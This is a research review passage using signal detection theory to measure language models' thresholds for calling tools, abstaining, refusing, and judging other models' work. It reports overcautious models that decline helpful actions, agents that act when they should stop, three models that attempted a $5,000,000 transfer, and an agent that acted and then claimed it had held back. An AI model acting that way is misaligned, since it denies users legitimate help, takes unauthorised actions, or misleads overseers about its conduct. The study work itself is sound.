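Training on correct labels greatly improved the authorship answers on news texts and textbook summaries, including texts by AI systems that supplied no training examples, but it lowered accuracy on chat messages to below chance. Practice at answering two-way questions can't explain these changes, because training on the same texts with an unrelated question about their topic left the authorship answers nearly unchanged.

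The model still represented the difference between AI-written and human-written chat messages after training. A probe fitted to the chat messages separated the two with a d' of 1.32, compared with 1.42 before training. The model had learned to use the signs of AI authorship in news, and in chats those signs indicate the opposite. Laubrock checked this message by message, using a probe trained on news texts in the original base model. The probe's scores for the 300 chat messages had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, and of 0.04 with those of the models trained on random labels. Word-frequency classifiers trained on the same news texts correlated less with the answers, at 0.32.

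The experiment shows that a small amount of training data can determine which answer a model treats its evidence as supporting. It doesn't identify what made the released models' authorship judgments worse. The developers' fine-tuning of OLMo 2 used about 940,000 conversations and lowered d' to about −0.5 on the newspaper segments and textbook summaries, whereas fine-tuning on Laubrock's 20,000 ordinary conversations left d' close to the base model's level.

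## How much evidence models require before they act

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a search engine or a payment system. At each step it decides whether to use one. Calling a tool without good reason can send money to the wrong account, and failing to call one can leave the task undone. In signal detection terms, situations that require action are the signal and acting is the yes response, so a positive c means a bias against acting.

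*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) tests how models decide whether to call a tool, using a benchmark of 3,652 requests. In 1,295 of them, a listed tool can do what the user wants. In another 1,295, no tool can, although one does something similar. For example, a user might ask for a student's grades when the model has a tool that looks up student records but can't retrieve grades. In the remaining 1,062, the right tool is listed but the user has left out a detail it needs, so the model should ask for it.

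Dong and colleagues found two models with almost the same score on When2Call and opposite habits. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of signal cases and the share of noise cases a model gets right. The last three rows of this table follow from the first two, if the bell curves have equal spread:

| | Gemma 2 9B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 65% | 64% |
| c | 0.76 | −0.64 |
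| d' | about 1.0 | about 0.9 |
| Calls a tool when it should | about 40% | about 86% |
| Calls a tool when it should not | about 10% | about 58% |

Gemma 2 9B should call tools more often and Phi-3.5-mini less often. But most of their errors come from weak discrimination, so even a perfectly placed threshold would raise balanced accuracy to only about 70% for Gemma and 67% for Phi.

The gap of 1.4 between the two models' thresholds is real, but the signs of the thresholds are harder to interpret because the benchmark has no natural zero from which to measure how reluctant either model is to act. Gemma 2 9B's threshold of 0.76 is barely above the 0.67 that random choice among the four replies would give.

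### Computing the evidence by rule

Dong and colleagues built a test called FLIPACT to supply that zero. Each question describes a physical situation and a tool, gives the goal of returning things to normal, and asks whether using the tool is a wise choice. Behind the words is a simple calculation:

1. The situation has a position v on one of six scales: temperature, light, moisture, how firmly parts hold together, how tightly something is sealed, or electrical power. The goal is always 0. The question expresses a distance of 1, 2 or 3 as "slightly", "very" or "dangerously".
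2. The tool has a direction δ, which is +1 or −1, and a strength μ of 1, 2 or 3. Using it moves the situation from v to v + δμ.
3. The evidence score ΔU is the distance from the goal before using the tool minus the distance afterwards:

ΔU = |v| − |v + δμ|

The right answer is yes if the score is above zero. A very dry room is at −2, and a humidifier adds 2, which brings the room to 0. The score is 2 − 0 = +2, so the answer is yes. A dangerously wet room is at +3, and the same humidifier takes it to +5. The score is 3 − 5 = −2, so the answer is no. Adding an industrial dehumidifier, which removes 3, completes a set of four questions:

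| | Very dry room (−2) | Dangerously wet room (+3) |
|---|---|---|
| Humidifier (+2) | ends at 0, score +2, yes | ends at +5, score −2, no |
| Industrial dehumidifier (−3) | ends at −5, score −3, no | ends at 0, score +3, yes |

All four questions require knowing what the two tools do and what each room needs. Each tool appears in one correct pairing and one incorrect pairing, and so does each room. A model that knows what a humidifier is for but ignores the state of the room will therefore get only half of the answers right. A simple classifier trained on the wording of the questions had an AUC of 0.498, which is about chance, so the vocabulary does not reveal the answers.

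The main set has 1,880 questions. The tool helps in 940 and makes things worse in 705. In the other 235, it works in the right direction but overshoots. For example, an ice bath with a strength of 2 takes a slightly hot person from +1 to −1, which is just as far from the goal, so the score is 0 and the right answer is no.

For each model, Dong and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the share of yes answers at each score:

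P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(ΔU − τ)))

The slope a measures discrimination, because each extra point of evidence multiplies the odds of a yes by e^a. The threshold τ is the value of ΔU at which the probability of a yes is 50%. A model with no response bias has a τ of 0, and a model with a positive τ answers yes too rarely.

Qwen3-8B has a slope of 0.44 and a τ of 2.78. Its curve gives a 41% chance of a yes at a score of +2 and an 11% chance at −2. Qwen3-32B has a slope of 0.58 and a τ of 0.14, and its chances at the same two scores are 75% and 22%.

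### Most models were too cautious

Dong and colleagues tested 44 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Within a family, discrimination generally rose with size. In Qwen3, the discrimination slope rose from 0.34 at 4 billion parameters to 0.58 at 32 billion. Qwen3.5 was the exception, peaking at 9 billion. Twelve models had slopes below 0.30, and some answered yes to almost everything and others to almost nothing. How readily a model acts therefore reveals little about whether it can tell when it should.

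Of the 39 models tested without written reasoning, 21 had a well-determined threshold within the range of scores, and 18 of those thresholds were positive. Another six models had estimated thresholds outside the range, four on the cautious side and two on the lenient side.

This caution lowered accuracy. Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3-32B discriminated about equally well, with slopes of 0.57 and 0.58, but τ was 2.68 for Qwen3.5-27B and 0.14 for Qwen3-32B. Qwen3.5-27B answered 62% of the questions correctly, compared with 69% for Qwen3-32B.

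A model's size does not determine its threshold. The January and June 2025 releases of Mistral-Small-24B have the same number of parameters, but the threshold (τ) was 2.18 for the first and −1.10 for the second. Within several families, larger models had thresholds closer to zero, but this trend is based on three to five models per family and disappears when all the families are pooled.

Language models assigned the tools' directions and strengths, so some of the answers counted as correct may be wrong. A model from another family relabelled 150 of the tools. It agreed on the physical scale for 92% of them and on the exact strength for only 67%, though it was never off by more than one step. Dong and colleagues then changed the strengths at random, at about the rate of disagreement, and recalculated everything. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and every threshold moved towards acting.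 Such labelling errors would therefore make models look less cautious than they are.

### Models respond to the sign of the evidence, not its size

A fitted curve rises smoothly, but the models' answers did not. These are the median shares of yes answers among the 21 models:

| Evidence score | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes answers | 14% | 17% | 13% | 40% | 43% | 52% | 46% |

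The rates of yes answers change in one step, between −1 and 0, and are roughly flat on either side. No model answered yes reliably more often at +3 than at +1.

The rule gives yes for every positive score, so a perfect model would also ignore the size of the score, and its rate of yes answers would rise from 0% to 100% in a single step. The models' rate levels off close to 50% instead, and their step is in a different place because they accepted overshooting tools about as often as helpful ones.

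That position is hard to interpret, because every question with a score of 0 involves a slight overshoot. The models may consider an ice bath acceptable for someone who is slightly hot, and many people might agree. But the models answered yes less often when an action was clearly pointless. When nothing was wrong, the median share of yes answers was 8%. When a tool lacked the electricity, water or fuel it needed, the share was 29%, compared with 66% for the same questions with the supply available.

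The flat levels change what τ means. If a model has one yes-rate for harmful actions and another for helpful ones, the fitted curve is in effect a line through two points. The average score is 3.22 higher for helpful actions than for harmful ones, and the midpoint between the two averages is −0.09. Measured in z units, the line rises by d' over a distance of 3.22 and has a height of −c at the midpoint. It therefore reaches zero, where the yes-rate is 50%, at

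τ ≈ −0.09 + 3.22 × c / d'

Dong and colleagues found that this formula reproduces the fitted thresholds almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.999, so the seven-point scale adds little information beyond the hit and false-alarm rates. For example, a model that says yes to 47% of helpful actions and 15% of harmful ones has a d' of 0.96, a c of 0.56 and a τ of about 1.8. This τ reflects too few yes answers to helpful actions of every size, not a requirement for nearly two points of evidence.

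Because the formula divides c by d', weak discrimination also exaggerates τ. A model with a c of 0.5 has a τ of 0.9 if its d' is 1.6, and a τ of 1.9 if its d' is 0.8. τ therefore moves towards zero in larger models partly because they discriminate better.

### Caution or a preference for "no"

Some of this apparent caution is a tendency to answer "no". Dong and colleagues tested 16 models and reversed the wording so that "no" favoured using the tool. This showed that the apparent caution of four models was mostly a preference for the word "no".

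Other models showed the opposite pattern. Phi-4, Mistral-Small-24B and three Gemma models agreed that using the tool was wise in only 19% to 36% of cases. When asked whether it was unwise or a mistake, they said yes in 75% to 90%. Since the action was right in half of the cases, these models were biased against acting, and a tendency to answer "no" can't explain it. The word "wise" can't explain it either, because at least 15 of the 16 models stayed cautious in five other wordings, such as whether the tool was appropriate or whether the person should use it.

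JEV, a commercial model, takes a statement and returns the probability that the statement is true. It produces no text, so it has no answer word to prefer. Its τ was 1.35, and its probabilities also rose in one step between −1 and 0. This kind of caution can therefore arise without any preference between words, although JEV alone can't represent the other 44 models.

### Whether a threshold carries over to other tasks

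People's thresholds are fairly stable. When people take two memory tests a week apart, with different words in each, their values of c on the two tests have a correlation of about 0.7. If language models were similar, a model that was cautious about humidifiers would also be cautious about calling tools.

Dong and colleagues checked this on four other benchmarks, using 18 models whose discrimination and thresholds they could measure well. The table gives the correlation of each FLIPACT measure with its counterpart:

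| Benchmark | Decision | Discrimination | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | Whether to call a listed function | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| QuestBench | Whether a problem contains enough information to solve it | 0.69 | −0.02 |
| When2Call | Whether to call a tool, ask, decline or answer | 0.67 | −0.01 |
| When2Tool | Whether the model would need a tool | 0.02 | 0.19 |

Discrimination carried over from FLIPACT to three of the four benchmarks. The exception was When2Tool, introduced in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), possibly because the right answer there depends on the model itself. Models can solve most of its easy tasks without tools, but almost none of its hard ones. Doing well therefore requires a model to predict whether it can solve a task without tools, which FLIPACT doesn't test.

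Thresholds carried over much less. The correlation of 0.51 on BFCL depends on the three models with the lowest thresholds and falls to 0.21 without them. On When2Call, adding two models with weaker discrimination changes the correlation from −0.01 to −0.46. Two halves of FLIPACT gave almost the same thresholds (a reliability of at least 0.97), so measurement error on that test does not explain the weak carryover. But the sample has only 18 models, and most of their thresholds are close together. A correlation of −0.01 in a sample of this size is compatible with true values from about −0.47 to 0.46, so a moderate correlation remains possible.

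The reversals can be large in individual models. Qwen3.5-9B was cautious on FLIPACT (τ = 2.88) but leaned towards calling tools on When2Call (c = −0.52). The smaller Qwen3.5-4B (τ = 2.93, c = −0.71) and Phi-3.5-mini (τ = 1.85, c = −0.64) did the same. Gemma 2 9B was cautious on both.

A second team found the same eagerness to call tools by another route. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, tested six models on When2Call, including both of these Qwen3.5 models. All six did well when a call was right and much worse when it was not. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activations into many separate features, to find features that accompany calling and features that accompany holding back. They then fitted a logistic curve to the difference m between the average strengths of the two groups:

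P(call) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(βm + β₀)))

If only the balance of features mattered, β₀ would be zero and the model would be undecided at m = 0. In all six models β₀ was positive, so the models were undecided only when the features for holding back were stronger. Shi and colleagues call this an intrinsic bias towards calling. This interpretation assumes that equal average activation means equal evidence, but the two groups contain different features, and a unit of activation may not count equally in both. The models' false alarms are stronger evidence of a lenient threshold than the sign of β₀.

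When2Call's design may partly explain why its results differ from FLIPACT's. Ross and colleagues deliberately made the requests that don't justify a call resemble those that do. This makes the noise cases harder, which lowers c even if the model's rule stays the same. Training may also contribute. Ross and colleagues note that public training data contain many examples of calling a tool when the prompt lists one and far fewer of declining to. Some models they tested had learned to call tools that weren't there. When the prompt listed no tools, Llama 3.1 8B still chose the tool call 67% of the time.

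The threshold can also depend on which replies the model can choose from. When JEV judged whether a tool call was right on When2Call, its criterion c was −1.15. When it could choose between calling, asking and declining, its c was 0.02, because it asked for the missing detail in most of the cases where that was the right reply. A model may therefore seem too ready to act only because it has no suitable alternative.

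The technical set-up can also affect c. Mistral-Small-24B had a c of −0.04 on the full When2Call test and 0.39 in a second run on 600 of its questions. The second run used different software and cut replies off after 8 tokens (words or word fragments) instead of 64. Replies without a readable choice count as not calling a tool, which may explain part of the gap. The other four models in the second run had nearly the same c in both runs.

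Letting a model reason in writing also lowered τ, from 2.78 to 1.69 in Qwen3-8B and from 2.67 to 1.57 in Qwen3.5-27B, with no reliable change in discrimination. In the models with 4 billion parameters or fewer, it mainly improved discrimination.

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that models often recognised a question as ambiguous when asked directly, but mostly answered such questions without asking what the user meant. Supplying retrieved documents made them even less likely to ask. A threshold measured from a model's stated judgments may therefore differ from the one it acts on.

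These results suggest that a model's threshold depends on the task and format, not on the model alone. Part of the threshold does seem to be shared across tasks. Within FLIPACT, models that accepted more harmful actions also accepted more overshooting ones (a rank correlation of 0.88). And when Dong and colleagues trained models to have lower thresholds on FLIPACT, their thresholds on other benchmarks fell too. A common cause can move a model's thresholds together even if they start at different levels on different tasks. A developer who wants to know how readily an agent will issue refunds therefore has to measure it on refunds.

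### Agents that should stop

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, tested decisions made over several steps. They built 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces, where agents can send emails, delete files or transfer money. The tasks in each pair are identical except for one change that means the agent should not act, such as a missing detail, a missing tool or two records that contradict each other. One task is to write a briefing on the approved 2024 version of a policy document. In the changed task, the registry lists 2025 instead of 2024, so the agent should refuse or ask for clarification.

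The researchers tested 17 models available in spring 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 did best, handling both tasks correctly in 59.5% and 59.4% of pairs. An agent that always acts, or always refuses, would score 0%.

In this study, abstaining is the yes response, and tasks where the agent should abstain are the signal. A positive c therefore means a bias towards acting, the opposite of what it means in FLIPACT and When2Call. All 17 models had a positive c, from 0.01 to 0.85, and for 15 of them the margin of error excluded zero. These agents were too ready to act, whereas most models in FLIPACT were too reluctant to act. The two studies have no models in common, so the difference could come from the models as well as the tasks.

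Discrimination (d') ranged from 0.99 for GPT-4o to 2.06 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the margins of error for these two models do not overlap. The models therefore differ in how well they recognise reasons to stop as well as in how readily they act. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7 tied for the highest score, but Gemini abstained less often. Gemini (c = 0.56) abstained in about 68% of the tasks where it should have and 6% of those where it should not have, while Opus (d' = 1.73, c = 0.01) abstained in about 80% and 19% respectively.

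An agent counts as abstaining in these figures if a language model judged from the agent's final message that it had refused or asked for clarification. This definition fits two kinds of behaviour poorly. In 17.8% of the tasks that called for abstaining, the agent took no harmful action but never told the user that anything was wrong. These runs count as failures to abstain, which raises c. Kimi K2.5 stopped silently in 37.6% of such tasks, so its c of 0.53 overstates its readiness to act. In another 2.6%, the agent acted first and then claimed to have held back, which counts as a hit.

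An agent also has to find its own evidence. In some tasks, the reason to stop appears only in what a tool returns. Liu and colleagues found that in 74% of failures on these tasks, the agent had received the warning sign and carried on. It may have missed what the sign meant, or noticed it and given it too little weight. In another 23% the agent never came across the sign, and in 3% it acted before the sign could appear.

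Signal detection theory prescribes a lower threshold for abstaining when a wrong action would do more harm. But the models refused or asked a question at about the same rate in tasks that change something, such as deleting files or sending messages (63%), as in tasks that only produce a report (62%). The two groups of tasks also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of stakes. Some of the models' actions are still hard to justify. For example, three models tried to transfer $5,000,000 from a personal account and failed only because the balance was too low.

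Liu and colleagues report that thresholds cluster by provider:

| | Models | d' | c | Average c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3 | 1.46 to 1.73 | 0.01 to 0.29 | 0.20 |
| OpenAI | 6 | 0.99 to 1.78 | 0.04 to 0.54 | 0.25 |
| Open-weight models | 6 | 1.27 to 1.44 | 0.35 to 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Google | 2 | 1.49 to 2.06 | 0.56 to 0.85 | 0.70 |

The clusters are loose. OpenAI's models cover more than half the whole range, Google has only two models, and the open-weight group mixes several developers.

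Thresholds also changed between releases from the same developer. From DeepSeek V3.2 to V4 Pro, c rose from 0.49 to 0.76, while d' hardly changed, going from 1.27 to 1.32. Liu and colleagues suggest that training that rewards action could produce this pattern. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, d' rose from 1.37 to 1.78 and c rose from 0.13 to 0.47.

The effects of provider and software are also hard to separate, because Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's models each ran in their own company's agent software, while the open-weight models ran in a program called OpenClaw. When the researchers moved Opus 4.7 to OpenClaw, its accuracy rose from 79% to 92% on tasks that called for abstaining, but fell from 76% to 70% on those that called for acting. GPT-5.5 barely changed after the same move.

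Instructions had a larger effect. Liu and colleagues added either one sentence saying that the agent may ask or decline when something is unclear, or a strict policy of checks to make before acting:

| d' and c | No addition | One sentence | Strict policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.49, 0.85 | 1.72, 0.42 | 1.90, 0.24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.32, 0.76 | 1.35, 0.38 | 1.80, 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.73, 0.01 | 1.79, −0.34 | 1.77, −0.65 |

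The single sentence lowered c by between 0.35 and 0.43, more than most of the differences between the providers' averages. The strict policy also improved discrimination in two models, raising the share of pairs handled correctly from 40% to 63% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 37% to 58% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. However, the researchers wrote the policy knowing which kinds of problem the benchmark contains. For Opus 4.7, whose threshold was already neutral, the policy lowered the share from 59% to 51% because the model now abstained in 41% of the tasks it should have carried out.

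## How prompts and explanations change refusals and verdicts

One added sentence made the agents in the AgentAbstain study much more likely to abstain. Developers also commonly use such instructions to get models to refuse unsafe requests and to check other models' work. In both tasks, the surrounding text clearly changes how often a model accepts the request or the work, but it is harder to show that discrimination stays the same.

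### System prompts and refusals

In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 13 models with 72 system prompts from eight families. The priority is direct help in the Answer family, preventing harm in Refuse, checking unclear intent in Clarify, and offering a harmless alternative in Safe Help. The other four families cover missing evidence, conflicting instructions, instructions embedded in quoted text, and tasks such as summarising harmful material. Each family has three levels of clarity. Vague prompts contain only the priority, explicit ones specify when it applies, and the clearest also include instructions for uncertain cases.

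Ten open models answered 850 requests, of which 600 were unsafe. Refuse prompts produced the lowest average c (0.302) and Answer prompts the highest (0.553), and all 13 models refused more readily under Refuse prompts than Answer prompts. For a model with the average d' of about 2.37, moving from the Answer average to the Refuse average would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 81% and refusals of safe requests from 4% to 7%.

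To compare the effects on c and d', Gupta and Tanwisuth used partial eta squared. This is the share of variation that a factor explains, after setting aside the variation that the other factors explain. They calculated it for all the data, for the ten open models alone, and for 28 requests that every model had answered:

| Partial eta squared | Prompt family: c | Prompt family: d' | Clarity: c | Clarity: d' |
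|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 models | 0.286 | 0.080 | 0.188 | 0.014 |
| Ten open models, 850 requests | 0.360 | 0.063 | 0.260 | 0.002 |
| All 13 models, 28 shared requests | 0.215 | 0.060 | 0.098 | 0.013 |

The choice of model mattered far more than the prompt, with values of 0.942 for c and 0.914 for d'.

In raw units the contrast between c and d' is smaller. The largest difference between families in d' that Gupta and Tanwisuth report is 0.21, from 2.25 for Evidence prompts to 2.46 for Answer prompts. At a fixed c, that difference moves the hit and false-alarm rates by about 0.1 each in z units, in opposite directions, while the change of 0.25 in c moves both rates by 0.25 in the same direction. By this measure, prompts affected the threshold about two and a half times as strongly as discrimination.

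These averages can also hide changes in individual models. The differences in d' between families varied in direction from model to model, and the analysis treats such variation as error. A prompt that raised d' in half of the models and lowered it in the other half would appear to have no effect. A developer who uses only one model can't assume that a new system prompt will leave its d' unchanged.

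As prompts became clearer, c fell from 0.506 for vague prompts to 0.435 for explicit ones and 0.363 for those with a fallback, while d' stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. But the prompts also differ in content. None of the 24 vague prompts contains "refuse" or "decline", whereas most of those with a fallback do. Even the clearest Answer prompts mostly mention refusing. The models may have refused more because they were told to, rather than because the instructions were more precise.

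### What counted as a refusal

Three of the 13 models were proprietary: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. To save money, Gupta and Tanwisuth tested them on only 28 to 30 requests each. The shared set of 28 contains eight unsafe requests, so each accounts for an eighth of the hit rate. Repeating the requests under different system prompts adds answers but no new requests. The d' values of 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.88 for Claude Opus 5.5 are therefore weak evidence about which model discriminates better. The main result also holds for the ten open models alone, so it doesn't depend on these three.

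The labels are a more serious problem. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, sorted the responses into six types without seeing the requests. Only refusals counted as yes, so a model that responded to a dangerous request with a clarifying question about its purpose scored a miss. Across all responses, Clarify prompts raised the share of clarifying questions from 32% to 47%. If these questions replace refusals of both safe and unsafe requests, c rises even if the model is no more willing to help with dangerous requests.

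The labelling model's instructions also class a refusal that offers a harmless alternative as "safe help", which again counts as no. A human rater checked 105 responses from the proprietary models and agreed with the automatic label on 69% of them. The rater classed 27 responses as safe help. The labelling model gave only five of these the same label, and labelled 15 as compliance, six as refusal and one as clarification. Whether a polite refusal counted as a hit therefore depended partly on how a small model labelled it. No human checked the labels for the ten open models, which supply most of the evidence.

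The positive c in every prompt family doesn't show that the models were reluctant to refuse, because five of the six types count as no. The same kind of offset arises on When2Call. The difference in c between Answer and Refuse prompts is more trustworthy than the individual c values, because it was in the same direction for every model. The study gives good evidence that prompts change how readily models refuse outright. Its evidence that discrimination barely changes is weaker, since changes in phrasing could hide a real change in d' or produce a false one.

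### A shift caused by irrelevant input

A larger test avoids some of these weaknesses. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) added a blank image to 1,319 harmless and 655 harmful requests that never mention an image. They tested 17 open models that accept images, some both with and without written reasoning, for a total of 22 settings. The judge that labelled the answers counted both flat and indirect refusals as refusals. A second judge agreed with it on 95% of the answers.

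The image clearly moved the threshold in 17 settings, making it stricter in ten and more lenient in seven. Refusals of harmless and harmful requests both changed clearly in 14 settings, and in all 14 they rose or fell together, as expected from a threshold shift. But d' also changed clearly in 11 of the 22 settings, falling in eight and rising in three. In the other 11, the margin of error for the change in d' included zero.

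An image placed after a request can't alter the model's internal states at the words of the request, yet refusals still shifted in most of the settings with this order. The image must therefore act at later positions, where the model forms its answer. This is consistent with a change in the model's threshold for refusing, although the model could also use those positions to reassess how dangerous the request is. Zhang and colleagues make no claim about whether the judgment of harm changes.

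The result means that a refusal threshold a developer measures on text alone may not hold once users can attach pictures. It also shows that a threshold can move for no good reason, because a blank image contains no information about the consequences of a mistake, whereas a system prompt may.

### Accounts of how an answer was reached

Companies increasingly use one model to check another's work. The work often comes with an account of how it was done, such as which sources the first model used and what it verified. A confident account might make the checker too ready to accept the work, or it might give the checker more claims to reject.

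In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues tested both possibilities on 19 tasks built from restaurant reviews. In one, a user wants the best French restaurant in Nashville, with requirements for budget, food and service. The checker sees four restaurants, seven review excerpts and an assistant's recommendation. The recommended restaurant either meets every requirement or violates exactly one, and an excerpt always reveals the violation. In this task, the wrong choice is too expensive, and one reviewer complains about an $80 meal for two.

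The researchers changed only the explanation that came with the recommendation. Some checkers saw no explanation, while others saw a four-step summary or a seven-step version that goes through the requirements one by one. The longest version adds an eighth step, a claim that the assistant re-examined one requirement and confirmed it. That claim is false when the recommendation is wrong. Five models judged every combination three times, which gave 4,551 usable verdicts. Rejection is the yes response, so a lower c means a checker is more inclined to reject.

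The accounts did not make the checkers credulous. They caught nearly all the mistakes whatever account they saw, and in 98% of the cases they caught, they named the requirement that the restaurant violated. What rose was the rate at which they rejected correct recommendations. These are the combined figures for the five models when the excerpts did not say which restaurant they described:

| Account | Mistakes caught | Correct recommendations rejected | Reported d' | Reported c |
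|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Four steps | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Seven steps | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Eight steps, with claimed re-check | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

With the longest account instead of none, false rejections rose from 58% to 96% in Qwen3-Next-80B, from 53% to 75% in MiniMax M2.5 and from 37% to 58% in Gemma 3 27B. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 became only slightly stricter, by amounts within the margin of error.

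Chen and colleagues attribute the effect to claims of verification rather than length, partly because false rejections stopped rising after the seven-step account. But the longest account has only one more step, so this comparison is a weak test of length. A better test would use an account of equal length with no claims of verification.

### Four verdicts out of 285

Chen and colleagues conclude that discrimination did not change and that the entire loss of accuracy came from a shift in the threshold. This conclusion depends on hit rates so close to 100% that a change in them would be hard to detect.

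The hit rate in each row of the table comes from 285 verdicts on mistaken recommendations. The checkers caught 281 of the 285 mistakes with no account and all of them with the longer accounts. Under the usual correction for extreme rates, those four extra catches raise z(H) from 2.15 to 2.92. This more than offsets the rise in false rejections, so the reported d' goes up slightly. Without the four extra catches, the hit rate would have stayed at 98.6%, and the rise in false rejections to 60% would have lowered d' from 2.4 to about 1.9.

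Each model judged the same 19 tasks three times, so the 285 verdicts are not independent, and the lack of misses is weaker evidence of a lower miss rate than it would otherwise be. If the verdicts were independent, a constant miss rate of 1.4% would produce no misses only about 2% of the time. Gemma's reported threshold and false-rejection rate imply that it made three of the four misses, so all three could come from one restaurant that it misjudged in every run.

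The problem is clearer in the figures for Qwen3-Next-80B. Its reported thresholds and false-rejection rates imply that it caught all 57 mistakes both with no account and with the longest one. Its false rejections rose from 33 to 55 out of 57. On those counts, d' fell from 2.19 to 0.67. A pure threshold shift is still possible, because the underlying hit rate could have risen from 99.1% to above 99.99% without changing the count. The experiment can't distinguish that from a large loss of discrimination. Either way, with the longest account the model rejected all the bad work and 96% of the good work, so its verdicts provided almost no useful information.

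Subtler mistakes would lower the hit rate enough for changes to be visible. The models' confidence ratings for each verdict might also help. Combined with the verdicts, they would show whether the models rejected bad work more confidently than good work, and an AUC could be calculated. Chen and colleagues instead compare wrongful rejections with correct acceptances, which are both verdicts on good work.

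### Labels on the evidence

Some of the false rejections occurred because the excerpts in the table's condition did not name the restaurant they described, so a complaint about prices could have applied to any of the four. When Chen and colleagues added the name to every excerpt, the odds of rejecting a correct recommendation fell by about two thirds. With the longest account, false rejections fell from 96% to 65% in Qwen3-Next-80B, from 75% to 54% in MiniMax M2.5 and from 58% to 30% in Gemma 3 27B.

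The researchers describe this as moving the threshold back towards neutral. At least part of the change is better discrimination, because the labels give the checker information it needs to tell right from wrong. The reported figures imply that Gemma with the longest account caught every mistake with or without labels, while its d' rose from 2.19 to 2.90 when labels were added.

Longer accounts still caused more false rejections when every excerpt had a label. The rate rose from 25% with no account to 65% with the longest one in Qwen3-Next-80B, from 26% to 54% in MiniMax and from 5% to 30% in Gemma. Without labels, in about 60% of false rejections the checker complained that it couldn't tell which restaurant an excerpt described. With labels this complaint disappeared, and in about half of the remaining false rejections the checker objected that no review positively confirmed some requirement.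 These stated reasons suggest that an account that goes through each requirement may prompt the checker to look for proof of each one and to treat missing proof as failure, but a model's stated reason may not be the real cause of its verdict.

Whether the extra suspicion is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how many recommendations are mistaken. Chen and colleagues consider 1,000 recommendations, half of them mistaken. A detailed account would prevent seven misses and add 105 false rejections, so it is worthwhile only if a miss does at least 15 times as much harm as a false rejection. If only a tenth of the recommendations were mistaken, the same rates would prevent 1.4 misses and add 189 false rejections, and a miss would have to be at least 135 times as harmful. Both ratios are rough because the number of prevented misses is again extrapolated from four verdicts.

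### Asking the checker to explain itself

A checker can also write the explanation itself. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models short programs, each in a correct and a faulty version, and asked whether the code met a written requirement. One prompt asked only for a verdict, another also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and a repair. Every model rejected more correct programs with the third prompt than with the first. The increase ranged from 4 to 52 percentage points and averaged 19.

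In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) repeated the study with six current models, checked the test material, and found a much smaller effect. The tests for one set of programs defined their checks but never ran them. Some of the supposedly correct programs were faulty, so the original scoring had counted justified rejections as errors.

| Correct programs rejected | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and repair |
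|---|---|---|
| After the first check of the labels | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| After further correction of the labels | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The further correction followed the discovery of defects in 79 programs that had passed the first check. It changes c as well as accuracy. If the models caught 99% of faulty programs, a false-rejection rate of 10.6% gives a c of −0.54 and a rate of 3.7% gives −0.27, so wrong labels would have accounted for half of the apparent bias toward rejection.

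With the corrected labels, the models accepted 1.0% of faulty programs when they gave only a verdict and 0.8% when they also had to explain and repair. The combined rates give a d' of 4.11 and a c of −0.27 for the short prompt, and 3.97 and −0.42 for the long one. The longer prompt therefore mainly made the models stricter. The small drop in d' is as uncertain as in the restaurant study, because the models accepted so few faulty programs.

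Stricter reviews can still be worth having because they can produce useful explanations and repairs, which a measure of the verdict alone doesn't count. Farrag estimates that, in 100 programs of which ten are faulty, asking for an explanation and a repair would add two false rejections but give the developer about nine repairs that pass the tests. When the models correctly rejected a faulty program, their explanations almost always identified the fault, according to other models that assessed them.

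### Similar accuracy, different leniency

Longer instructions made judges stricter in another setting too. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) asked ten models to mark 600 answers to very hard exam questions, with the verified answer shown next to each one. They tested every model with three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 60 judge designs. Accuracy ranged only from 92.7% to 98.3%, but the designs differed in the kinds of errors they made. Acceptances of wrong answers made up 81.3% of errors with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with a long prompt that contained detailed rules and examples. The level of reasoning effort made almost no difference.

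This share, which Vaugrante and Hagendorff call leniency, depends on how many right and wrong answers the test contains, so it is not equivalent to c. Suppose 400 of the 600 answers were wrong and a judge erred on 5% of each kind. It would make 20 wrongful acceptances and 10 wrongful rejections, for a leniency of 67%, even though its threshold was neutral. The drop in leniency between prompts is still informative, because the judges saw the same answers under every prompt.

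The differences between models are less certain. On 124 answers on which at least 90% but not all of the designs agreed, leniency ranged from 0% for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Terra and gpt-oss-120b to 100% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The judges' own majority verdict served as the correct one, so a leniency of 100% means that whenever Gemini 3.7 Flash disagreed with the majority, it accepted an answer that the majority had rejected. Another Gemini model wrote the answers, so a preference for familiar-sounding text may contribute to this result.

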